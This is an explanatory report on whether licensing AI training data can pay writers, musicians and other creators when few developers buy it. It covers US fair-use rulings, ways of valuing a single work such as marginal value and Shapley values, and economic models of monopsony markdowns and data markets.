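# Will licensing AI training data pay creators when few companies buy it?

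## Who buys training data, and who is supposed to be paid for it?

Training data is the text, images, sound and video that developers use to build generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, and music and image generators. Much of it is under copyright. For years developers copied it from the open web without paying. More recently, rightsholders have sued, and a few large developers have begun to sign licences with a few large rightsholders. Whether these licences can bring in money for writers, composers, performers, photographers and illustrators depends partly on the law and partly on how prices are set when there are few buyers.

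Whether creators are paid also depends on who holds the rights. Here, a creator is the person who made a work, and a rightsholder is whoever holds the copyright or the right to license the work, often a publisher, record label or picture agency. A developer that buys a licence usually pays the rightsholder. The creator's share depends on a separate contract, which may not include terms on AI.

### What developers do with a work

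In pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, splits it into short fragments called tokens, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the errors. Repeating this across the text produces a model that writes fluently and has a good deal of general knowledge. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), an economics report for the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, puts the quantity of training data in the millions or billions of items and notes that removing one dataset at this stage only weakly affects the model's performance. So the developer wants a large volume of data but can do without almost any particular seller.

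Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as contracts for a legal assistant. The data's relevance to that purpose matters more than its volume. Farchy and Blain call a relevant dataset crucial and assign no value to an irrelevant one. Demand is narrow but can be strong. Developers can also commission new material instead of licensing existing work. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI labs, has annual recurring revenue of $450 million.

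Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks about yesterday's election, the system finds several documents and gives their text to the model, which writes its answer from them. This creates continuing demand for new documents, because last year's archive cannot answer the question. The economist Christian Peukert cites a field experiment on news recommendation in which the benefit of personalised suggestions fell to zero after a day and a half without new data on what the reader had clicked. That experiment concerned click data rather than articles, so it only loosely supports the point about freshness.

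Farchy and Blain propose setting the price by what the finished product does: a basic rate for general-purpose models, an intermediate rate for specialised cultural or media models that do not compete with the works, and a high rate for those that do. They reject charging little for pretraining and a lot for other uses, because a developer could buy works at the pretraining rate and then use them for fine-tuning, and the seller would have trouble finding out. Their scheme is easier to police, but the developers with the most money mainly sell general-purpose models, so they would pay creators the lowest rate.

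### The buyers

Farchy and Blain describe the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, as an oligopoly of American companies. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic took 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Those three firms alone bring it to about 2,770, and US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The estimate is a year old, leaves out consumers, and comes from an investor in Anthropic. It also measures who sells models, which is only an indirect measure of who buys data.

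Direct evidence on data purchases is limited. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who work at Open Data Labs, collected 78 deals from 2020 to 2025 and describe the market as relatively concentrated among a few buyers. They relied on company filings, announcements and press reports, but most transactions are private, so their list shows which companies have publicly known deals, not how much each company spends. They also call the market fragmented because each contract has its own terms and there is no standard price. Sellers therefore face few buyers and have little idea what other sellers were paid.

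Peukert names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon among the firms that have signed licensing deals, and explains why there are so few. Negotiating, auditing and integrating a large content agreement takes specialised staff and substantial capital, which startups lack. Some deals are also exclusive, formally or in practice. On this account, licensing itself helps keep the number of buyers down, so stronger copyright may not bring in more of them.

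Farchy and Blain argue that developing a model creates no value in itself and that the money comes when companies deploy it. They would therefore have the businesses that build products on foundation models pay, as well as the handful of firms that train them.

### The sellers

The potential sellers are a few organisations with large catalogues and millions of people with small ones. News Corp, Reddit and the big record labels can negotiate directly with a developer. Independent journalists, artists and community forums mostly cannot. Peukert thinks their work may be just as valuable for training, but that it is harder to track and license, and their rights are harder to enforce. In the New York litigation against OpenAI alone, publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

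Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 pay the person who made the material. The other 17 pay only an intermediary. But the creators left out of those deals are in different situations. A News Corp reporter has at least drawn a salary for the articles the company licenses, whereas a Reddit user wrote for free, and a freelance writer may have sold a piece outright years ago for a fee that didn't account for AI.

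Giving every creator firm legal rights might not be enough to get them paid adequately. In the mathematical model in *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026), creators own their work and can strike deals without friction, but a buyer with market power still pays too little to sustain good work.

### The regimes

Six arrangements recur in the debate:

- An individual deal is a contract between one developer and one rightsholder at a price they negotiate.
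- A voluntary collective licence comes from a collecting society, a body that licenses many rightsholders' works together, collects the fees and distributes them; if it covers the society's whole repertoire for one fee, it is a blanket licence.
- An opt-out rule, such as the European Union's, lets developers train on a work unless the rightsholder objects.
- A compulsory licence is permission that the law grants in return for a fee set by a public body, and rightsholders cannot refuse it; an Indian government committee has proposed one.
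- A levy is a charge that the law imposes on a product or on revenue, with the proceeds going into a fund for rightsholders or creators.
- A data dividend pays a whole population or user base for the value of the data they supplied, without counting individual works.

These arrangements differ mainly in whether a rightsholder can refuse and who sets the price. In an individual deal or a voluntary collective licence, the rightsholder can refuse, and the price depends on what the developer would do without the licence. An opt-out rule also allows refusal, but it treats silence as consent and sets no price. Compulsory licences and levies replace bargaining with a public decision. Farchy and Blain, who found direct negotiation rare in France, would still try a voluntary marketplace before anything mandatory. Peukert prefers a compulsory licence, largely because it would give small developers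 the same access as large ones. He discloses that he is a member of two German collecting societies, VG WORT and GEMA.

### What a developer can do without paying

In the United States, whether AI companies must pay for training data depends on fair use, which permits some copying without permission or payment. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to language models and reached similar results for different reasons. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He also approved of buying printed books and scanning them, but not of keeping a library of pirated copies, according to his summary, reproduced in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*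 (2025). The dispute over the pirated copies led to a $1.5 billion settlement. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on a thin record, even though its books came from pirate sites. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he thought training on protected works would generally be illegal and that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". The judges disagreed about market dilution, the idea that large numbers of AI-written books can harm authors even if none of them copies an author's text. Alsup rejected the idea, and Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* treats this disagreement as one of two with broad implications for training.

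Later rulings have not settled the matter. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first ruling of its kind from a US appeals court. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw and generated no new text, and the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. The Kadrey plaintiffs must wait to appeal because Judge Chhabria wants their question considered on appeal together with other cases. He will not hear argument on their remaining claim, over Meta's use of torrents, until February 25, 2027. In San Jose, Judge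 Eumi Lee heard argument on October 21 over Anthropic's use of song lyrics and did not rule. The biggest pending decision is Judge Sidney Stein's in Manhattan, in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs in that case, and the US government has sided with fair use.

The part of Bartz about scanning may affect prices as much as the part about training. If it stands, a developer that wants a book can buy one copy, scan it and train on it. A licence for the same book would then be worth little more than the cost of the copy and the scanning, plus whatever the developer will pay for clean files or for an end to litigation. Retrieval looks different from training. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither party before Judge Stein, argues that training the models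 behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A win for OpenAI on training alone would therefore hurt sellers of archives far more than sellers of news.

Each licensing deal that a developer signs also strengthens rightsholders' argument against fair use. In 2025 the Kadrey plaintiffs alleged that no author had licensed a work as AI training data or been asked to, according to the synopsis of the United States District Court, N.D. California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). By October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, was telling Judge Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training exist and that harm to the market counts against fair use.

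### A yardstick for income

The headline value of a licence says little about what a creator receives. A simple formula follows the money down:

Income per creator = B × r × c × (1 − a) × s ÷ N

B is the revenue the charge applies to, r is the rate, and c is the share of the money due that is collected. The collecting society's deduction is a, s is the creators' share after publishers and labels have taken theirs, and N is the number of creators paid. For a fixed-fee deal, the fee replaces B × r.

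As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a 1% charge applies to $100 billion of revenue and half the money due is collected. The collecting society keeps 15%, and creators get half of the rest, shared among two million people. Each receives about $106 a year. With perfect collection, no deduction and nothing for publishers, each would receive $500. Changing those three terms can't raise the payment further, because none of these shares can exceed 100%. The revenue, the rate and the number of people paid can vary by factors of hundreds, so most of the disagreement between regimes ought to be about them. These payments are averages, and where popular works earn more, the typical creator will get less.

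Whether such a sum is meaningful depends first on how it compares with what creators already earn. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, found that full-time authors had a median income of $10,000 from their books in 2022, and $20,000 including other writing-related work. In Britain, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society put median earnings from writing at £7,000 in 2022 for people who spend at least half their working time on it. These figures cover only writers, and musicians and illustrators may earn different amounts. A reasonable if arbitrary floor for a meaningful payment is $1,000 a year, a tenth of the American median for book income.

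Recurrence also matters, because a single payment does not help anyone plan the next book. So does reach, which is whether the money gets to creators without a large publisher. A deal can do well on one test and poorly on another, as HarperCollins's licence does. It pays $5,000 a title, which the publisher splits equally with the author. The author's $2,500 is well above the floor in the year it arrives, but it recurs only if the developer renews, and writers without a publisher like HarperCollins get no such offer.

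## What is one work worth to an AI model?

A developer has no reason to pay more for a work than the work adds to its model. Economists call that addition the work's marginal value, which is how much worse the model would be without that work but with all the others. The total value of a collection is how much worse the model would be without any of it. When works can substitute for one another, the two values can differ greatly.

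Suppose a developer can choose among 1,000 interchangeable works. All 1,000 together are worth 100 units of value to it, and any 900 of them are worth 99.5. The last 100 works add only 0.5, or about 0.005 each. If the developer pays each work's marginal value, it pays about 1,000 × 0.005, or 5 units, in total. It keeps the other 95, even though it would have no model without the works.

More buyers would raise creators' income but not their share of the value. Competition can push the price of a work up to its marginal value but no higher, because a developer that finds one work too expensive can use the other 999. Texts do not wear out, so ten competing developers could each license the whole collection. Each work would then earn 0.05 instead of 0.005, but the creators would still receive only 5% of the value. Buyers with market power can pay less than marginal value.

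This result depends on creators selling separately. Suppose also that 500 of the 1,000 works would be worth 90 without the rest. If the owners of the other 500 withdraw together, the developer loses 10, or 0.02 a work, which is four times the 0.005 it loses when one owner withdraws alone. If all 1,000 withdraw, it loses 100, or 0.1 a work. Nick Vincent, who writes about the valuation of training data, argues that no technical procedure can settle which group to measure, because the choice depends on how well creators can organise. He would calculate values for economic sectors, firms and interest groups, and probably not for individual people or books.

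Real collections are far larger than 1,000 works. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag notes in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write. A book of 100,000 words is perhaps 130,000 tokens, or less than one part in 100 million. If a developer valued the whole collection at $1 billion and divided that by length, the book would get about $9. For the book to reach the $1,000 floor, the collection would have to be worth about $115 billion a year. Books are probably worth more per token than the average web page, but they would need to be worth over a hundred times more to reach that floor. The $9 is also an average share, which is more generous than the book's marginal value.

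At sums like these, the cost of a contract matters a great deal. Meta (2025) argued in its brief in Kadrey v. Meta that authors, not publishers, usually hold the rights to license trade books for training. A developer would therefore need hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations, if not millions, over works that it said had negligible individual value. Meta had an obvious interest in this conclusion. A collecting society could spread the cost of contracting over many works, but that would not make any of the works more valuable.

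### How to measure a contribution

The most direct way to measure a work's value is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions, a method called leave-one-out. This matches the definition of marginal value exactly, but it is prohibitively expensive because every work requires a full training run. Farchy and Blain also point out that it fails when works overlap. If two owners hold nearly identical datasets, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero even though the model needs one of them.

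The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, deals with the overlap. It averages what an owner adds over every order in which the owners could arrive:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of owners, S is any group of owners that excludes owner i, and v gives the value of a model that uses only a given group's data. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orderings of the owners in which exactly the members of S come before i.

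Suppose A and B own nearly the same crime novels, and C owns cookery books. A model trained on A's books, B's books or both is worth 60. Adding C's books raises the value by 40 in each case, and a model trained on C's books alone is worth 40.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
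| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Leave-one-out would give A and B nothing and C 40. The Shapley values add up to the full 100, which is why they appeal to people designing royalty schemes. Farchy and Blain describe one such scheme from 2024, by J. T. Wang, Deng and colleagues. The developer trains a model on a small base dataset, adds the owners' datasets one at a time, and records after each step how likely the model is to produce a given output. The developer repeats this in different orders and divides the payment for that output according to each dataset's average gain.

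The Shapley value has two problems as a way of paying creators. The first is the amount of computation, which grows with the number of possible groups of owners. Three owners can form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but 30 can form more than a billion. Farchy and Blain judge that the exact method takes too much computation to use at scale. They cite a test of an approximation on 80,000 images, while the most popular image generators train on hundreds of millions or billions. The second problem is that the Shapley value divides a sum of money that somebody has already agreed to pay. Applied to the 1,000 interchangeable works, it gives each 0.1, twenty times the marginal value. A developer that can do without any one of them has no commercial reason to pay that price, so a law, a court or a collective refusal has to make it pay.

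Methods that need less computation estimate the same quantities less reliably. Influence functions calculate, without retraining, how the model's parameters would shift if a work had slightly more weight. Farchy and Blain describe them as either very imprecise or very computationally demanding. A related technique, TRAK, simplifies the model first. On a fairly small music dataset, its estimates had a correlation of only about 30% with the results of retraining. A newer variant, In-Run Data Shapley, tracks how much each training step improves the model's predictions and barely slows training. But it measures a dataset's contribution to general performance, so it can't identify which generated songs drew on a particular songwriter's work, and nobody has validated it at large scale.

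Similarity methods compare a model's outputs with its training data, without examining the model's internals. One team fine-tuned an image model on a single picture, generated new images with it, and checked whether a similarity search ranked that picture among its top ten matches. The search did far better than chance, but it also credited many images that had contributed nothing. Resemblance is also weak evidence that a model used a work, since two photographers can take much the same picture of the same bridge.

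Marking the data in advance gives firmer proof. ProMark, which Adobe researchers helped develop, hides a distinct watermark in each group of training images. If that watermark appears in an image the model generates, the model drew on that group. But the developer has to add the watermarks before training, so the method doesn't work for images that existing models were already trained on, and it remains a proof of concept. Sag concludes that no current technology can reliably trace which works influenced an output. AI developers therefore have no equivalent of the play counts that music services can use to set payments.

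### What the Llama experiments found

Kadrey v. Meta produced some of the few public measurements from a large developer. Meta's brief relied on an expert who called a single book's contribution to performance "infinitesimally small and negligible". Vincent quotes press coverage of the case saying that one book changed the model's performance by less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, which Meta's expert regarded as noise. Vincent also relays an objection from the AI researcher Lucas Beyer that such a number means little without the model's size, the length of training and the variation between experiments. Two training runs on identical data can give different scores. If the difference between them is larger than the effect of a book, the experiment can't detect that effect, and 0.06% is a detection limit, not an estimate of the book's value.

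Meta also tested books as a group by replacing some of Llama's usual training data with books from LibGen, a large pirate library, then retraining the model and comparing the results (dev.ua, 2025). According to a Business Insider article that newscontroller (2025) reposted, adding science, technology and fiction books improved performance by 4.5% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, the gains reached 5.5%.

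These results fit quite well with the idea that one work adds little when many others could replace it. If one book added 0.06%, a hundred would account for the whole 6%, but Meta drew on a far larger library, so the true average per book must be much smaller. Oddly, fiction alone did better than fiction with science and technology books. The extra books may have added little, or the 1.5-point difference may be noise. The test also measures only how much better the books were than the text they replaced.

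Both sides in the case had reasons to play down the value of books. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Kadrey and his fellow plaintiffs wanted to show that Meta had no need to pirate. They pointed out that it had also built "non-LibGen" models, and wrote that the infringement had made its models only "marginally better" than some competitors'. This may have been sound legal strategy, but it makes a high price for the books harder to justify.

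Meta's conduct suggests that books as a class were worth a lot of money. Judge Chhabria found in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that books make "especially valuable training data" because they are long, consistent and generally well written, which helps a model handle long passages of text. He also recorded that Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, that would license 20,000 books.

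None of the Llama tests converts a benchmark score into dollars. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas identify this as a general gap, since machine-learning researchers measure data's contribution in accuracy, not prices. A Swiss study of Google search, by the economist Ernst Fehr's consulting firm, did try to estimate a monetary value for a whole class of works. As Farchy and Blain summarise it, the firm began with about 1 billion francs of search revenue and attributed 55% to searches relevant to news. An experiment suggested that 70% of users would not have used the service without press content, and the firm assigned publishers 40% of the resulting sum. This gives 154 million francs, roughly 15% of the revenue. Farchy and Blain think the method is open to dispute and hard to generalise. The 40% is a judgement about fair division, not a measurement. The 70% comes from removing all press content at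 once, and no single newspaper's absence would drive away that many users.

Models also memorise some works far more than others. According to Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, researchers found that one version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of that book, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Kadrey. This difference may not justify a proportionally larger payment to J. K. Rowling. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified that models can reproduce famous lines that appear thousands of times in the training data, and models probably memorise famous books for the same reason. If so, removing the one licensed copy might change the model very little, and the marginal value of Rowling's book could be low too.

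### When a work is scarce

Judge Chhabria gives an example of the opposite situation. If the only bridge in an image model's training data is the Golden Gate Bridge, a user who asks for a bridge will probably get an orange-red suspension bridge. One photograph of a different bridge would noticeably improve that model, while a ten-thousandth photograph of the Golden Gate would not improve it at all. A work earns more when the developer has no substitute for it, whatever its artistic merit.

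In its strategy documents, Meta describes licensing as a "surgical lever" for getting fairly small amounts of data that it couldn't obtain otherwise. Its brief explains why a news archive or Reddit is easier to license than trade books. A big news publisher owns its articles and can supply current information and decades of factual text under one contract, and Reddit can supply a large volume of conversation. So the developer is partly paying to avoid separate negotiations, and that part of the price belongs to whoever assembled the collection.

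Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026, so developers find some material worth buying. Sag warns against treating such deals as prices for training. He says that in several of the best-known ones, developers are mainly buying reliable access and the delivery of content for retrieval. Reddit, for example, doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts.

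Fresh news is hard to replace only briefly, if at all. Dozens of outlets report the same election result within minutes, so a developer needs only one of them. An exclusive investigation has no substitute on the day it appears, but copyright does not protect the facts in it, and other outlets can soon report them in their own words. An individual article is therefore worth little to a developer after a few days, so publishers sell a continuing supply of new ones.

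The scarce part of a specialist archive may be the files rather than the copyright. Meta's economic expert gave the example of an agreement for access to legal opinions that were already in the public domain. A developer will pay for clean, organised or unpublished material even when no permission is needed to use it. An archive or database company can earn money this way, but the people who wrote the documents may have no claim to that money.

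Fine-tuning gives individual creators a better chance because the datasets are small. If a company adapts a music model to one composer's style using 200 of her recordings, removing one makes little difference, but removing all 200 leaves no product. She controls the whole set, so her marginal value is close to the total value. But as Judge Chhabria noted, copyright protects expression and not style, so the company could hire other musicians to record in a similar style and train on those recordings. Her price can't rise far above the cost of that imitation unless buyers also want her name, which in many places they would need her consent to use.

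Music without that distinctiveness sells cheaply. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that licences for independent tracks cost €0.30 to €2 each, so a musician with 100 tracks would get €30 to €200. Video sells for $1 to $4 a minute.

### Free and synthetic substitutes

Whether developers can do without licensed works altogether depends on what counts as a substitute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat open datasets as competition that holds down prices in private markets, and their examples include Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free copy of much of the web. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, according to Judge Chhabria's ruling, and most of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. Common Crawl charges nothing, but it contains a vast amount of copyrighted text, so developers can rely on it only as long as the law lets them.

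Material that is actually in the public domain is a much weaker replacement. Sag argues that there is too little public-domain and licensed text to train cutting-edge language models on it alone. He is sceptical about licensing, and his argument concerns the largest models. Smaller or more specialised models need less text. If he is right, a legal rule against unlicensed training would considerably raise the value of each remaining work. In the example of the 1,000 works, each work between the 500th and the 900th adds about 0.024, nearly five times as much as each of the last hundred. A developer with fewer works to choose from would be buying in that earlier range.

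Synthetic data, meaning text or images that a model generates for use in training, replaces some purchases. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think developers can partly substitute computing power for data by generating it, but that synthetic data can't fully replace varied human material for unusual cases and new subjects. They say nobody has yet measured how far the substitution goes. Because synthetic data comes from models trained on human work, it reduces repeat sales more than the need for human writing.

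Farchy and Blain raise a longer-term worry that if AI output drives human creators out of business, later models will train increasingly on the output of earlier ones and may degenerate. They think this gives developers a self-interested reason to fund new human work. It is a good reason for the industry as a whole but a weak one for any single developer, because new novels and songs also improve its competitors' models, and losing one novelist would make no detectable difference to its own models.

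## How does having few buyers lower what creators are paid?

A developer has no reason to pay more for a book than its marginal value, which is small for a typical book. A developer with few competitors can pay even less. Economists call the gap between an input's value to the buyer and the price paid a markdown. The size of the markdown depends on how many sellers drop out when the price falls.

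### The markdown

Suppose a market has only one buyer (a monopsony), which pays every seller the same price. It has licensed 100 works at $10 each. To get one more, it must offer $10.20 and pay that price for the others too. The extra work costs it $10.20 plus 20 cents more on each of the first 100, or $30.20. The buyer will stop at 100 unless the next work is worth at least $30.20 to it, so it ends up paying about $10 for works worth about $30.

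In general, the buyer chooses the quantity q that makes (v − p) × q as large as possible, where v is the value of the last work it buys and p is the price, which rises with q. Its profit peaks when

v = p + q × dp/dq = p × (1 + 1/ε)

which rearranges to

p = v × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

Here ε is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of works on offer rises when the price rises by 1%. In the example, a 2% higher price brought in 1% more works, so ε is 0.5 and sellers receive 33% of the value. If ε were 3, they would receive 75%.

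The markdown is smaller with a few buyers (an oligopsony) than with one, because each buyer considers only how a higher price raises the cost of its own purchases. In the simplest model, the price becomes v × ε ÷ (ε + s), where s is the buyer's share of all purchases. Four equal buyers would pay 67% of the value when ε is 0.5.

The supply of already published works hardly depends on price. A novel from 2015 exists whatever a developer offers for it, and the offer affects only whether the author signs. With ε near zero, the formula gives a price near zero. In practice, the price stops falling when signing is no longer worth the trouble, or when the rightsholder thinks it would lose more than the payment by helping a competitor.

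The supply of new works responds more to pay, because a writer who earns too little can take another job and a publisher can put its articles behind a paywall. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish existing data from new data, and think the flow of new data is already slowing or moving into private deals. But ε may be low for most new books, because readers pay for them and a small licence fee rarely affects whether someone writes one. The highest ε should be for material that people make to order for training, because experts can refuse the work if they don't like the rate.

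The formula assumes that every seller gets the same price. A developer that negotiates with each seller separately can offer her the least she would accept, so sellers willing to settle for little do worse than they would under a single price.

### Selling the same work to every buyer

Monopsony theory fits labour markets better than it fits training data. A nurse can't work the same shift at two hospitals, so hospitals bid against each other and the wage rises. A novel is what economists call nonrival, because one developer can license it and leave it available to everyone else. *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021), for instance, models an intermediary that sells one dataset to established firms and potential entrants at the same time.

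Two developers therefore don't need to outbid each other for the novel. When a second developer arrives, the author gets a second fee, but the price the first one pays may not change. If five developers each pay her $3, she gets $15. If three of them close, she gets $6, even though the markdown hasn't changed. She loses less if the remaining two take over the others' customers and so pay more for the work.

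A work may also be worth less to a developer once its rivals have it. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes this as a negative externality between buyers. Suppose an archive is worth 10 to a developer that has it alone. If it is worth 6 to each of two developers that share it, selling to both can raise up to 12. If it is worth only 4 to each, selling to both would raise at most 8, so an exclusive sale is better. Exclusivity makes developers bid against each other, but it helps only sellers whose material has no close substitute. According to *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023), real data markets usually don't guarantee sole ownership.

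Creators often sell through a platform or an agency, and competition among these middlemen may not help creators. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) models platforms that compete for a user's data and sell it to a data buyer. In the model, the user gains nothing however many platforms there are, while the data buyer gains because the platforms hold overlapping information and undercut each other. A photographer whose pictures are with five competing agencies could be in much the same position as the user.

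### Bargaining power and legal rights

Large rightsholders and collecting societies negotiate their prices, which depend on what each side would have if the talks failed. Suppose a society holds works that raise a model's value from 80 to 100, and the developer can't lawfully use them without a licence. A deal creates a gain of 20, and if the two sides are equally able to hold out, they split it and the fee is 10.

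Buyer power affects how a developer and a society split the gains from a license. A developer that can credibly refuse to negotiate might pay only 2, while a society that can do the same might get nearly 20. Having few buyers hurts the society mainly by making it harder to wait for a better offer. If it has ten equal licensees, refusing one loses it a tenth of its income, but if it has only one possible licensee, refusing loses it everything. Sales to other developers don't make up for a refusal, because the society could have made those sales anyway.

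The law affects how much the developer and the society can gain from a deal. If a court lets developers train on the work without paying creators, the developer has a model worth 100 without any deal. A deal then adds nothing, so the fee is zero, however united the society's members are.

When the law is unsettled, the fee can resemble a lawsuit settlement. Suppose the developer trains without a licence and both sides think it has a 30% chance of losing in court and paying 40. The expected payment is 12, so, ignoring legal costs, they should settle for about that much. This is more than the 10 the society would get if the law clearly required permission. For copying that has already happened, the payment can exceed 20, because the developer can no longer choose to do without the works.

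Deal prices reflect both the value of the works and the risk of a lawsuit. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists 73 data deals, several of which involve parties in litigation. The paper interprets this as a sign that those parties were hedging against a court ruling rather than negotiating at arm's length.

A low fee can have different causes. A total of 2, like the society's, could result from a powerful developer or from owners selling separately. For example, if 20 owners held the works and losing any one of them cost the developer 0.2, each would get half of that, 0.1, for a total of 2. A strong society could raise the fee in both cases, but not if the fee were zero because developers could train for free. A ruling against fair use would create something to bargain over, but it wouldn't improve anyone's bargaining position.

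A right to payment can also weaken creators' threat to leave a platform. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, that sells the work of two creators alongside AI images trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker creator earns money only when her own pictures sell. If they didn't sell, she would leave and take her data with her, so the platform keeps the price of human work low enough for her to find customers. Once the platform must share its AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of human work, and her customers switch to AI.

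Both creators still end up with more money than before, but this result depends on there being only two of them. On a real platform with thousands of similar photographers, losing one would hardly affect the AI, so the platform would have little reason to protect anyone's sales.

### When others have already sold

Similar works can also lower the price by making sellers willing to accept less. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect for personal data, using the example of two people whose characteristics are so closely correlated that a platform that knows one can predict the other. The first person cares little about privacy and sells her data. That reveals most of what the second wanted to protect, so he will accept very little for his own. His data in turn reveals hers, and the platform can buy both sets for close to nothing.

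In the formal version, each person's data are an imperfect record of what she is like, and the price doesn't fall quite so far. If both people put a value of 1 on their privacy, the platform pays each of them

p = (2 − ρ²)² ÷ [2 × (4 − ρ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between them. The price is 0.50 when they are unrelated and 0.17 when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.9, buying from both costs 0.44, less than the 0.50 it would cost to buy from just one.

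Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, extend the argument to large numbers of consumers. An intermediary buys data about consumers' preferences, removes their names and sells the data to a producer. It pays each consumer in proportion to how much less the producer would know without her data. As the number of consumers grows, each payment falls towards zero and the total paid stays below a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's profit keeps growing. If the producer instead uses the data to set a personal price for each consumer, the payments don't fall to zero, because some of what makes each consumer different can be learned only from her.

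For creators, the equivalent of lost privacy is competition from the model. A romance novelist might refuse a licence because she doesn't want to help a developer produce rival romances. If thousands of other novelists have already licensed their books, the rivals will appear anyway, so refusing protects her very little. She may then accept a fee far below the harm that AI romances do her. The comparison is weaker for creators who object on principle, since their reason for refusing doesn't depend on what others do.

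In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, competition between the platforms that buy data does not fix low prices and can make society worse off. Competition may raise prices somewhat if people spread out across platforms, because each platform then learns less about the other platforms' users. But creators have no comparable way to spread out, because several developers can license the same novels.

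Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted mediator that would process everyone's data and remove anything that reveals information about people who chose not to sell. Doing this to a novel would mean removing the features it shares with other novels, such as its genre. For creators, the closest substitute is an agreement to sell together.

### A game between creators and one developer

People who sell personal data already have it, but creators have to make their works first. Dai and colleagues add this step so they can study how low prices affect the quality of new work. Their model has many creators and one AI firm, which wants to find the best answer to a user's question, represented as a number, X. Each creator's work is an estimate of X with two sources of error. One is her own and shrinks as she puts in more effort. The other is common to many creators, such as a fashionable plot or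 a widespread prejudice, and a parameter β measures how closely each creator follows it.

The firm first offers each creator a price per unit of effort. She then chooses how much effort to make, and each unit costs her more than the last. The firm buys all the works and combines them into its best estimate of X. The firm's revenue equals the precision of that estimate, which is one divided by its variance.

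If the firm can take works for free, these creators make no effort because they have no other income. With strong individual rights and no transaction costs, the firm pays, but too little. Effort is proportional to price, so the supply elasticity ε is 1, and the markdown formula gives a price of half the marginal value.

Having few buyers affects original creators more than imitators. Each unit of effort from a wholly original creator (β = 0) adds the same value, however many she has already supplied. The firm pays her half that value, so she makes half the socially optimal effort. For imitators, each extra unit adds less than the one before, since the firm has seen similar work. If they cut back, their remaining effort becomes more valuable, which limits how far the firm wants to push down the price. In a very large market of identical imitators, effort settles at about 79% of the socially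 optimal level. Dai and colleagues call this difference between original creators and imitators the originality penalty.

Income falls by more than price does, because pay is price times effort and both fall by the same proportion. Original creators get 25% of what they would receive at the efficient price per unit, and imitators get about 63%. An imitator has less to lose because her work is often redundant and would earn little even in an efficient market. The gap does not mean that the firm pays original creators a lower rate than imitators.

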